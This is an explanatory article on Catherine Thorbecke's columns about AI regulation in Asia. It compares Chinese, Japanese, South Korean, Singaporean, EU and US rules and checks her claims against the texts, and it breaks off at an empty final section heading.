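# Catherine Thorbecke's columns on AI regulation in Asia

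## Who is Catherine Thorbecke, and which AI rules does she write about?

Catherine Thorbecke writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, the American news company's commentary section. She previously reported on technology for CNN and ABC News. Since 2024, several of her columns have covered how Asian governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and what policymakers in Washington could learn from them.

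Those columns are a small part of Thorbecke's output. Between June 2025 and February 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reprinted her columns on robots as colleagues, the TikTok deal and the money in Chinese video generators. In the English edition of the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, she describes the chief executive of the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI and reports from China's main AI conference. She opened 2026 with *Six AI Questions I Want Answered in 2026* (2026), which starts with "slop", the flood of low-quality AI-generated content. She usually writes about companies and products, and discusses regulation where it affects them.

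### The columns on AI rules

The columns below cover AI rules or closely related government policy. Where a date comes from a reprint, the original may have appeared a few days earlier.

- 26 July 2024: *What's wrong about 'Chat XiPT' is bigger than China*, in which Thorbecke takes up Beijing's push to build socialist values into chatbots.
- 9 August 2024: *Japan's soft AI stance is betraying its anime artists*, on the threat that AI imitation poses to Japan's creative industries.
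- September 2024: a column in the Taipei Times on what the United States can learn from China's AI rules.
- 25 March 2025: a column in the Taipei Times (2025) on why Japan lags in building and using AI.
- 6 October 2025: *The AI Suicide Problem Knows No Borders* (2025), on chatbots and vulnerable users in China and the United States.
- 2026: *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not*, on AI companions for old people in Japan, South Korea and China.
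- 10 September 2026: *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), on the planned safety talks between the two governments.

A further column from 2024, *China hasn't destroyed the tech sector. It's sharpened it*, is not about AI rules, but it helps explain why Thorbecke takes Chinese regulation seriously. She does not believe that heavy state intervention has stopped Chinese innovation. She grants that the government crackdown of late 2020 hurt. By her figures, the number of start-ups fell by 50,000 between 2018 and 2023, and the market value of Alibaba and Tencent shrank by hundreds of billions. But she argues that Beijing has given the industry a mission, national strength, and that Chinese firms are catching up with Western ones. Her evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. She also credits American export controls with pushing China towards self-sufficiency, so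 the industry's progress does not show how much the crackdown contributed, if anything.

Thorbecke's column on ageing is only partly about AI regulation, because the remedy it proposes is mostly money. She spent a couple of days in Tokyo nursing homes, where she watched staff hand baby-sized plush robots to residents. Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and South Korean welfare programmes have already given old people 14,000 "Hyodol" dolls that talk using ChatGPT. She worries that governments will buy such devices to avoid paying carers properly, and cites research that put carers' wages barely above the legal minimum. She also reports that, in the same research, nursing homes that adopted robots lost fewer workers and tended to give better care. She is less sure about companion chatbots. She suggests that the engineered friendliness that alarms people when the user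 is a teenager might do a lonely 90-year-old some good, but leaves open whether regulators should treat the two users alike.

### What a column can and cannot establish

Thorbecke's columns do not give Bloomberg's position, as a notice on the reprints states. An opinion column is good evidence of what its author argues, but weaker evidence for the facts in it. For her October 2025 column, for example, Thorbecke tested how a Chinese chatbot would treat a suicidal user. She tried some of the methods on DeepSeek that an American teenager had reportedly used to get round ChatGPT's safeguards, and DeepSeek kept urging her to call a hotline or talk to someone close. She calls the experiment "purely anecdotal" and points out that the boy had talked to ChatGPT for months, which may have weakened its safeguards.

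She cites the China Media Project in support, a research group that prompted chatbots in English and Chinese and found them more cautious in Chinese. Her column names three chatbots but then reports a result for "all four". The slip doesn't weaken her argument, but it is a reason to read the column for her opinion and to check the content of a law in the law itself or with lawyers who have read it.

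Tribune Content Agency, an American syndicator, distributes many of Thorbecke's columns, and newspapers and websites abroad reprint them in full, often when the Bloomberg original is behind a paywall. An editor who reprints a column may give it a new headline, which can make one column look like two. A headline may also be more strongly worded than the text. "Betraying", in the Japan Times headline about anime artists, could be her word or an editor's.

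### The rules as they stand in December 2026

A rule is binding if an authority can act against a company that breaks it, for instance with a fine or an order to stop. Voluntary guidance describes what a government considers good practice, but companies are free not to follow it. Light-touch regulation relies on such guidance and on existing law, and adds few new duties or penalties for AI companies.

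| Place | Main instrument | In effect since | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, with later rules on AI labels and AI companions | August 2023; labels 1 September 2025; companions 15 July 2026 | Yes |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | June 2025, fully from September 2025 | A law, but without penalties |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes, with fines after a grace period of at least a year |
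| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, most recently for AI agents | 22 January 2026 (AI agents) | No |
| European Union | EU AI Act | August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Yes, though some deadlines have moved |
| United States | No general federal law; state laws and executive orders | Varies by state | State laws are |

China has no single AI statute, but its companies must obey "measures" on AI issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Each set of measures builds on the last. For example, the labelling rules of September 2025 carry out duties set by the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025). Mulrenan (2026) writes in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* that China has yet to enact laws directly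 targeting AI, which is a fair summary of the legislature's acts but leaves out the CAC's measures.

The companion rule is the main Chinese change of the second half of 2026, and Thorbecke wrote about an early stage of it. In October 2025 she noted that the CAC's new AI safety framework, published the month before, listed emotional dependence on human-like chatbots among its risks. That framework was guidance, but the CAC published draft rules on 27 December. The binding final version took effect on 15 July 2026, about ten months after the framework, and was narrower than the draft, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. That day, China's two largest AI platforms closed the services that let users create their own AI characters, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports. Millions of people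 had formed relationships with those characters, and they had ten days' notice of the closures.

Japan and South Korea both have general AI laws. Japan's sets no penalties, while South Korea's lets the government fine companies that break certain articles, according to a comparison by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The fines are small. The law firm Linklaters puts the maximum at 30 million won, or about $20,000, in *Five Things to Know* (2026).

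The EU AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, is law in all member states. The EU has deferred some of its deadlines because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance are not ready. Other parts already bind the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. How much they must report depends on how a single definition is read. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes that definition as the weak point of the duty.

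The United States is the hardest country to summarize because Congress has passed no general AI law and states are making their own rules. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) reports that state legislators had introduced some 1,500 AI bills in 2026 by the time it was published. It also describes a White House plan for federal legislation that would limit what states can do. The think tank Brookings notes that President Trump has also issued an executive order against state AI rules. An executive order instructs federal agencies but does not repeal state laws.

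US policy on AI is also uncertain. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies urged him to have new models tested and approved before release. Days later Trump put off signing an order that would have increased oversight, as the computer scientist Stoica (2026) recounts. Thorbecke complained in September 2024 that the US had no federal AI regulation, and that has changed little since.

Several of China's neighbours have moved further than Washington:

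- Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts systems into three levels of risk. Companies have a year to bring their existing systems into line, and six months more if those systems serve healthcare, education or finance.
- Taiwan's act dates from 14 January 2026 and so far places most of its duties on the government. Companies must warn users about products that the government deems high-risk.
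- Malaysia's digital minister has promised a bill for early 2027.
- Indonesia had two presidential regulations waiting for signature in September.

Linklaters still counted most of Asia, early in 2026, among the places that rely on voluntary guidelines.

### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore is the clearest case of that reliance. On 22 January 2026, the day South Korea's act came into force, its media and technology regulator launched a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. No AI law requires companies to follow the framework. It advises them to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's actions, whether that is the firm that built the model, the firm that sold the agent, or a team inside the company that uses it. A person should approve any step that is high-stakes or impossible to undo. Companies should test agents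 before and after they go live, log what they do, and set alarms for odd behaviour. Users should know what an agent can do and whom to contact when it fails.

Guidance can still influence a company when the regulator has other powers over it. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes how this works in Singapore's banks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses them, reviewed how a selection of banks managed AI in 2024 and published the good practices it found. It cannot fine a bank for departing from these practices, but it inspects banks and can consider them when judging how risky a bank is. A bank that falls short may face closer scrutiny. The authority therefore expects banks to know what their AI systems do, test them, and keep records that an inspector can read. This gives a loan applicant some assurance that the bank has checked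 the model itself rather than simply trusting the company that sold it.

Kashyap would extend the method to hospitals, and argues that countries still drafting AI laws could adopt it immediately. The method is limited because it relies on a regulator's power over licences, which applies to banks and hospitals but reaches the model's developer in California only through the terms a bank can get into its contract. Kashyap says a bank whose supplier refuses to disclose its tests should do more of its own testing, use the model for fewer tasks, or do without it. That is sound advice for a large bank, but a small clinic that depends on one supplier would find it harder to follow, and the maker of a chatbot for the general public may hold no licence that a regulator could threaten.

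None of the Thorbecke columns listed above takes Singapore as its subject, so her view of this approach remains unknown.

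## What does she think the United States can learn from China's AI rules?

Thorbecke thinks the United States can learn from how China writes narrow laws against known harms and revises them with the industry. She made this case in her Taipei Times column in September 2024, arguing against the popular view that regulation would slow American companies and let China win the race to build the best AI.

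She starts with OpenAI, which had just released models that it said could "reason" and had acknowledged that they raised the risk of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Congress had still passed no AI rules against such catastrophes or against nearer harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Thorbecke replies to those who feared losing to China that the country was advancing quickly under both heavy oversight and American export controls. Chinese regulators had dealt with near-term harms one at a time, courts had protected artists and voice actors, and the government had withdrawn some of its harshest demands when companies objected. She concludes that China is no excuse for American inaction, and adds that technology companies were citing competition with China to oppose regulation long before the AI boom.

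She concedes that an autocracy can impose strict rules much more easily than a democracy can, and that Beijing also wants to preserve social stability and the party's power. She mentions only in brackets that part of the safety testing checks whether a chatbot's answers align with socialist values, a feature that a critic would put first.

### What the rules require

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes three sets of rules. The first covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were setting the agenda for public debate. Platforms must therefore "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities. But the rules also limit price discrimination, let users turn recommendations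 off, and protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Academics and journalists did much to bring about the protection for workers by documenting the dangers facing food-delivery riders.

These rules also created the algorithm registry, which the later rules reuse. Developers whose algorithms could influence public opinion must tell the government how they trained the algorithms and on which data, and must assess their security.

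The deepfake rules followed in November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. They require a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public and ban fake news. Thorbecke credits them with protecting people whose likeness is used without their consent. That is a generous reading, since the rules only require platforms to prompt users to get the person's consent. The state also had its own reasons for acting. In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), Thorbecke reports that the minister of state security ranks deepfakes and influence operations above every other AI danger because they could ruin social stability.

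The interim measures on generative AI came last. Thorbecke writes that developers must share details of their training with the government and pass stringent safety tests. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is milder. Providers must explain their training data to inspectors on request, and those whose services could sway or mobilize the public must "carry out" a security assessment. The stringent requirements came some months later, when the CAC's standards group issued a document on exactly how to test training data and answers for illegal content, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. So Thorbecke describes the practice correctly, but much of it comes from a technical standard that few foreign readers of the measures will have seen.

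Lawyers call this approach "vertical" because each application gets its own set of rules, whereas the "horizontal" EU AI Act covers nearly all applications at once. The main advantage of vertical rules is speed. Zou and Zhang (2025) point out in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the interim measures went from first draft to final text in about three months, while a law passed by China's legislature can take years. They see the resulting patchwork of overlapping rules as the drawback.

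### How far the regulators gave way

Readers can easily check Thorbecke's claim that regulators softened their demands, because both the draft and the final text are available in English. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of the April 2023 draft, and the final text followed in July.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
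|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy | Generated content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
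| Overreliance on AI | Providers must guard all users against it | Providers must guard minors against it |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Socialist values | Required | Required |

The accuracy requirement alarmed companies most, because a language model produces likely text and cannot guarantee that it is true. Sheehan called the requirement a "potentially insurmountable hurdle". The change in scope may have mattered even more, since a company can now train a model and use it in-house without being subject to the measures.

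Thorbecke is right that the regulators gave way, but she doesn't mention that users lost protections as a result. The regulators dropped the ban on profiling and the protection of adults from overreliance. They also added a duty for providers to report users who break the law, and kept the political requirement.

It is harder to prove that industry caused the changes. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, had to infer from companies' public statements what they probably told the CAC. Zou and Zhang do attribute the narrower scope to the consultation. They also find that the final text puts more weight on developing the industry, and cite a prominent Chinese law professor, Wang Liming, who considers falling behind technologically China's greatest danger. This is awkward for Thorbecke, because the race argument she rejects in Washington seems to have had some success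 in Beijing, and it helped produce the flexibility she admires.

### The court rulings

Thorbecke doesn't name the rulings she means, but two from early 2024 match her description. In February, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI image service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In April, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings were used in a text-to-speech product and awarded her 250,000 yuan.

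Both support her, with reservations. The winner in Guangzhou was a company that held the licence to Ultraman, not an artist. She also calls such rulings "precedents", which overstates their force, because one Chinese court's decision does not bind the next as an American appeal court's would. The Supreme People's Court issued a more authoritative statement in 2026. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the court's opinion makes the provider of generative AI software liable only if the provider was at fault, so proof of harm is not enough.

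### Does China's progress answer the race argument?

When Thorbecke wrote that China was advancing in spite of its rules, there was less evidence for this than there is now. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Baidu's Ernie Bot flopped in 2023 after a launch at which the company showed only pre-recorded demonstrations. Today the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by some months. Their makers built them under what Singer and Sheehan think may be the world's heaviest compliance burden.

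This refutes the claim that strict rules must cripple an industry, though China might have advanced faster without them. The export controls complicate the comparison here too. An expert interviewed by the Rajawali Institute at Harvard says American policy has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories. Singer and Sheehan add that Beijing has been streamlining compliance for three years to avoid damaging its companies.

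There is a bigger gap in the argument. China's measures apply to services for the public and leave research alone. Its record therefore tells us about rules for chatbots and says little about rules for building the most powerful models, which is what Californian lawmakers had just voted for. Thorbecke half recognizes this. She recommends narrow laws for known risks, and for "the far-off existential dangers" she suggests only that regulators work more closely with the industry. On the biological weapons with which she opens, the China of 2024 had little to teach. (It has since begun to take frontier risks more seriously.)

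Two months earlier, she had been gloomier about Chinese regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that a research centre under the CAC was developing a model trained on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, which two newspapers nicknamed "Chat Xi PT". In her July 2024 column, reprinted by the Taipei Times (2024), Thorbecke calls the push for chatbots with socialist values "the latest roadblock" in China's effort to catch up. She writes that the political tests give companies painstaking extra work and that limits on experimentation can impede innovation. According to the summary published with her column in the Japan Times, the difficulty "will likely hurt" China's attempt to match American chatbots. But she warns Western readers against finger-wagging, because she thinks the lesson that a chatbot cannot have political beliefs of its own applies everywhere.

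The two columns are only just compatible. In July she describes the drawbacks of one requirement, and in September she writes that China is advancing "in spite of" all the requirements, which acknowledges that they are a burden. Still, someone who read only the September column would not guess that she considered part of the safety tests a roadblock. If she had said so, it would have been clearer that she was advising the United States to copy the labels and perhaps the registry, but not the test of values.

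The July forecast has not held up well. American models still lead, and in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) Thorbecke quotes a Huawei chairman who wonders whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that Americans debate. But official values probably don't explain the gap. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* identifies two probable methods of control, which are extra training that teaches a model acceptable answers and filters that block keywords. Both are applied after the model has learned most of what it knows. Some companies have their chatbots refuse every question about Xi, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024). A model that does so can still write good code. Much industrial AI has no political content to censor. The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions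 is overblown* gives the example of a Huawei model that monitors the ropes on mine cars for faults.

China's AI rules mainly hurt people who want a straight answer about Chinese politics, including some outside China. Ito and Takaguchi's *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* examines how the influence of Chinese models is spreading to Japan, where developers can build on the open ones.

### Censorship, enforcement and the courts

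The most serious objection to Thorbecke's advice is that the rules she recommends studying are also the legal basis for censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) traces the demand for official values through each set of rules, including the requirement that training data exclude material the authorities have banned. Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) describes a system of public and private censors who now have powerful AI to help them.

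Sheehan accepts that information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules, but argues that a democracy could use their disclosure duties, audits and technical standards to oversee automated decisions. This is convincing for labels, because viewers learn the same thing from a label in any country. The registry would be harder to adopt in the United States. A Chinese company has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people, so political influence triggers supervision. Congress would need a different trigger, such as how dangerous a model is, and China's rules don't help in choosing one.

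Companies rebuild or withdraw products to comply with China's AI rules, which they would be unlikely to do if the rules were meaningless. Some sceptics still dismiss the rules because the party can ignore them whenever it likes, and enforcement has been uneven. Singer and Sheehan note that the 2023 clause on overreliance had no detail and no follow-up.

A Chinese voice actor can sue a company, but no Chinese court can annul a regulation issued by the CAC, which drafts, interprets and enforces the rules. An American company can ask a judge to strike down an agency's rule, and a law that told chatbots which political values to uphold would almost certainly fail under the First Amendment. Some of the speed that makes China's method attractive comes from the absence of such checks. Thorbecke's remark about autocracy covers this in general terms, but she never asks how much of the method would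 work in a country where companies can challenge regulations in court. Her best defense is that consultation doesn't depend on autocracy, since American agencies also publish drafts and invite comments, though more slowly.

### The rules on human-like chatbots

China's rules on AI companions came almost two years after the column and fit its account well, because they address one known harm, emotional dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must remind users how long they have been chatting after every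 two hours of continuous use, and must alert a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life appears to be in danger.

The regulators again weakened their draft before finalizing it. The draft would have required companies to get a user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would weaken this requirement because nearly all the companies rely on such data, and the final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. The draft also required companies to have a human take over when a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make matters worse, and Latham & Watkins list no such duty in the final rules. The regulators kept the socialist values clause, as they had in 2023.

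China's 2023 draft rules would have protected adults from overreliance, but the final measures protected only minors. Regulators restored the protection for adults in 2026, which suggests that softening a rule to please an industry can mean having to rewrite it later.

Thorbecke's account leaves out how companies may respond to a narrow rule. Maynard recounts in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent removed its companion chatbots on 30 June, two weeks before ByteDance and Alibaba closed theirs. He explains that English-language reports that the companies had removed their "agents" were confusing because the Chinese word here meant companions, not software that carries out tasks. The maximum fine, about $30,000, can hardly have frightened the companies. An order to shut down a service is a more serious threat, and they may have thought it simpler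 to withdraw the feature than to make it comply.

China also learns from American rules. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, two months before the Chinese draft appeared. Both require chatbots to remind users to take a break, after three hours in California and two in China, and to direct suicidal users to help. Singer and Sheehan suspect that the similarities are not a coincidence, because Chinese experts follow American rules closely and often adapt them. The two systems differ most in enforcement, because California lets injured users sue, while China relies on the CAC.

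### California and Congress since 2024

The Californian bill in Thorbecke's column would have held companies liable if their AI helped to cause "severe harm". OpenAI wanted the matter left to Congress, and AI entrepreneurs and researchers warned in an open letter that the bill would let "places like China" take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. That month he also signed several narrower bills, including some on deepfakes. These were closer than the vetoed bill to the lesson Thorbecke drew from China. A year later he signed a milder law on frontier AI, requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents.

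Congress has, in effect, taken her advice once, with the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This remedy is more direct than the consent prompt in China's deepfake rules.

Others have since taken up Thorbecke's theme. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, complains that American proposals treat China as the last country to join a system that the West must first design, even though China already has an extensive system of its own. In her October 2026 column, Thorbecke was still resisting the race argument, which holds that if Silicon Valley does not build all-powerful AI first, China probably will.

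## How does she judge Japan's and South Korea's lighter rules?

Thorbecke thinks Japan is too lenient with companies that train AI on its artists' work, although she wants the Japanese to use far more AI. Her columns on South Korea are mainly about spending, and she thinks the government is gambling on a national AI model. Both countries are democracies that want to attract AI companies, so in some ways they are closer models for Washington than China, whose narrow, binding rules she presented as a lesson in 2024.

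### Anime and Article 30-4

In *The AI betrayal of the artists who define Japan* (2024), the Straits Times reprint of her August column, Thorbecke argues that Japan must update its laws to protect anime and manga artists, whose work gave the country its influence abroad while its technology companies struggled. She objects to "a vague update in 2018" to copyright law, which officials interpreted as letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission.

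That update produced Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. It widened an existing exception for text and data mining, which Ueno dates to 2009 in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Since the 2018 change, Article 30-4 has let anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that the work expresses. Using a program to extract statistical patterns from a film does not count as enjoyment in this sense, unlike watching it. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

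Suppose a Tokyo company wants to build an image generator and copies every frame of a popular anime about a fox detective.

- It may train a general model on the frames without asking or paying the studio, even if it plans to sell the product.
- The finished model may draw new characters in the anime's soft watercolour style. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs regards a style as an idea, which copyright does not protect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT 'Ghibli Craze' Sparks Japan's Response*.
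- The company may not train the model further on this one series so that it produces the fox detective on demand. The purpose would then include letting people enjoy the original drawings.
- If the studio sells a database of its frames to AI developers, the company may not copy that database for free, because doing so would ruin the studio's market.
- Neither the company nor its customers may publish a generated picture that closely resembles the fox and derives from the original. Lawyers treat learning and generation as separate phases, as WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* explains, and Article 30-4 does not excuse an infringing picture in the second.

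These limits come largely from the "General Understanding", which a government sub-committee published on 15 March 2024. The review drew 24,938 public comments, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025). Thorbecke mentions the review and its "nearly 25,000" comments, but by August the resulting document was five months old. The document does not bind the courts, so the law is still vague, as she says.

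The rule on style probably worries artists most. An illustrator may have little to sell except a recognizable way of drawing, and a competitor can now train AI to imitate it for free. The German broadcaster DW cites a 2023 survey in which 94 per cent of artists expressed concern about AI.

It is less clear that a stricter Article 30-4 would help them against American companies, because a court must first decide whether Japanese law applies. WIPR lists factors that make it more likely to apply, such as a data-collecting program on a server in Japan, or a service that sends copyrighted content to Japanese users. If a company trains its model in California and sells it in Tokyo, Japanese law might therefore apply to the pictures the model produces but not to the training.

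### Slow adoption, with light rules

Seven months later, in March 2025, Thorbecke complained instead in the Taipei Times that Japan, home to some of the earliest neural network researchers, had fallen behind in both building and using AI. By her figures, Japan produced no foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) between 2019 and 2023, while the United States produced 182 and China 30. In one survey, only 9 per cent of Japanese consumers said they had used generative AI, compared with 39 per cent of Americans in another.

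She doesn't blame regulation for this. Successive governments had supported AI, and the Japanese were the least nervous about it of 32 nationalities in an Ipsos survey. But most Japanese said they did not understand it well, and only a quarter expected it to improve the economy within three to five years, compared with 72 per cent of Chinese. She also mentions the common view that Japanese companies excelled at making physical objects and neglected software.

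Her remedy is a "whole-of-society vibe shift", led by business because few Japanese trust the government. She thinks companies should adapt large foreign models into useful products, retrain their workers and promote their products more. The state, in her view, should teach AI in schools and cut red tape for foreign engineers, including those whom President Trump's immigration policy drives from the United States. In June 2024 Thorbecke had already held up Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up that aims to build energy-efficient models, as an example to Silicon Valley.

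### Slop and collective bargaining

By November 2025, Thorbecke had returned to the subject of artists. OpenAI had released Sora 2, a video generator with a feed like TikTok's, and users were filling it with anime characters. *Will AI Turn Japan’s Soft Power Into Slop?* (2025) starts with a United Nations report that blamed low pay, long hours and weak intellectual property protection for the danger facing Japanese animation. She argues that AI threatens to make all this worse, but also gives Tokyo a second chance to help the workers behind a $21 billion industry.

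In the full Taipei Times text, Thorbecke proposes that companies disclose their training data and pay for the work they have already used, and that the government strengthen unions so that animators can bargain over AI.

Disclosure would help artists in court. An artist who sues over a generated picture must show that it resembles the original and derives from it. Under the General Understanding, a judge can normally presume that the picture derives from the original if the model trained on it, but artists can seldom prove the training while companies keep their data secret. The legal case for payment for past training is weaker, because Article 30-4 allows much of that copying without payment. Japan would have to change the law or persuade the companies to pay.

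Persuasion has had some effect. The Japanese legislator Akihisa Shiozaki noticed that Sora 2 produced excellent copies of Japanese characters while Mickey Mouse and Superman were missing, which suggests that OpenAI could block characters when it wanted to. After Japan complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners "more granular control" and a share of revenue "soon". When Thorbecke tried the app, it refused some of her requests for anime characters, but Naruto, Doraemon and Totoro still appeared throughout the feed.

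Thorbecke offers the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a model for the unions. She says the writers won the right to decide how and when to use AI, which slightly overstates what they won. Their agreement stops studios from forcing writers to use AI, but a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. Hollywood's writers also had an established union, while she describes Japanese animation as long resistant to organizing.

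Thorbecke's wishes for faster adoption and stronger protection are mostly compatible. A care home or a factory doesn't need a model that can draw Totoro, and she doesn't ask for looser rules on AI in her March column. The two aims can be compatible even in animation. The studio K&K Design already uses a customized image generator, and the anime expert Roland Kelts told DW that there are too few young artists for the work. Thorbecke accepts that AI could fill such gaps if the workers have a say.

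She wants Japanese companies to build on large foreign models, but the makers of those models have often trained them on the work she wants to protect. If Japan charged for training data, a developer in Tokyo would have to pay, while an American rival that trained its model abroad might not. Japan could avoid this by charging for any model sold in Japan, wherever it was trained, but she doesn't go into such details.

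### The "most AI-friendly country"

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not resolve the artists' complaint. It creates a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national AI plan, and directs the state to support research, computing and education. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the act only lets the government investigate and offer guidance. Copyright, privacy and other existing laws still apply.

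Mickey Mikitani, the head of the internet company Rakuten, argues for this approach in a commentary printed in the Taipei Times. The government's stated goal, from a 2024 white paper, is to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", and Mikitani thinks it suits Japan unusually well. Three in ten Japanese are 65 or older, so AI can do work that employers can't find people to do, and the public isn't afraid of it. A law without penalties lets companies experiment and encourages them to talk openly to the government. Access to training data draws American developers such as OpenAI into joint projects, while elsewhere developers and copyright owners fight long court cases.

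He denies that this means neglecting safety. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, and the resulting framework helps developers of advanced AI manage and report risks without the threat of fines. If companies can get guidance without hiring lawyers to defend themselves, they may well share more about what goes wrong.

Mikitani's company builds language models and gains from cheap training data. That doesn't make him wrong, but his own figures weaken his argument. He reports that only half of Japanese companies use generative AI, compared with more than 90 per cent in the United States, China and Germany. China has heavy rules and Germany is subject to the EU AI Act, so if strict regulation were the main obstacle to adoption, Japan should be ahead of both. Thorbecke's explanation, that Japanese people and companies don't yet see what AI is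 for, fits the figures better. Light rules may still help Japan attract developers, but that is a separate matter from getting Japanese companies to use their products.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea chose a binding law with light penalties. The headline of Telecom Live's *A Breakthrough Law Won't Kill Korea's AI Revolution* defends the law, but the article has no byline, so it can't be treated as Thorbecke's view. She doesn't compare Asian rules with the EU's in her 2025 columns on Japan and on national AI models.

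The AI Basic Act puts most of its duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Health care, energy, finance and recruitment are all in scope, as The Star's *AI law* (2026) notes. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the text translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), it must first work out whether its product is high-impact, and may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. It then has to do the following:

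- tell its customers in advance that the product uses such AI;
- plan how to manage risks and protect users;
- explain the software's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically possible;
- have people supervise the system;
- keep records of these measures.

A separate rule for generative AI requires a clear watermark or an audible notice on content that people would find "difficult to distinguish from reality", according to Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law*. Games and animation can carry the label in their metadata so that it doesn't interfere with the visuals.

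The fines, of at most 30 million won (about $20,400), will not start before 22 January 2027. The act imposes them directly for only a few failures, such as not telling users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. A company that leaves a label off a fake video would normally first receive an order to correct this, and would be fined only if it ignored the order.

| | Japan | South Korea | European Union |
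|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | None in the AI Promotion Act | None in the AI Basic Act | Eight practices |
| Duties for risky uses | None in the AI Promotion Act | Risk plans, explanations, human oversight, records | Similar, plus proof of compliance before sale |
| Labels on realistic AI content | Voluntary | Required | Required |
| Highest fine | None | 30 million won | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if that is more |

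South Korea's fines are far smaller than the EU's. Firstpost's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) gives the EU's range as 1 to 7 per cent of turnover, so a company with sales of $1 billion could owe $70 million for the worst offences. Mulrenan notes that South Korea also has no equivalent of the EU's bans. But its law took effect all at once, and Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first fully implemented "horizontal", or all-industry, AI regime. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) suggests that Seoul could become the world leader in AI safety regulation while Brussels pauses some of its own rules, but that seems doubtful when South Korea's fines are so small.

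### Too vague and too weak

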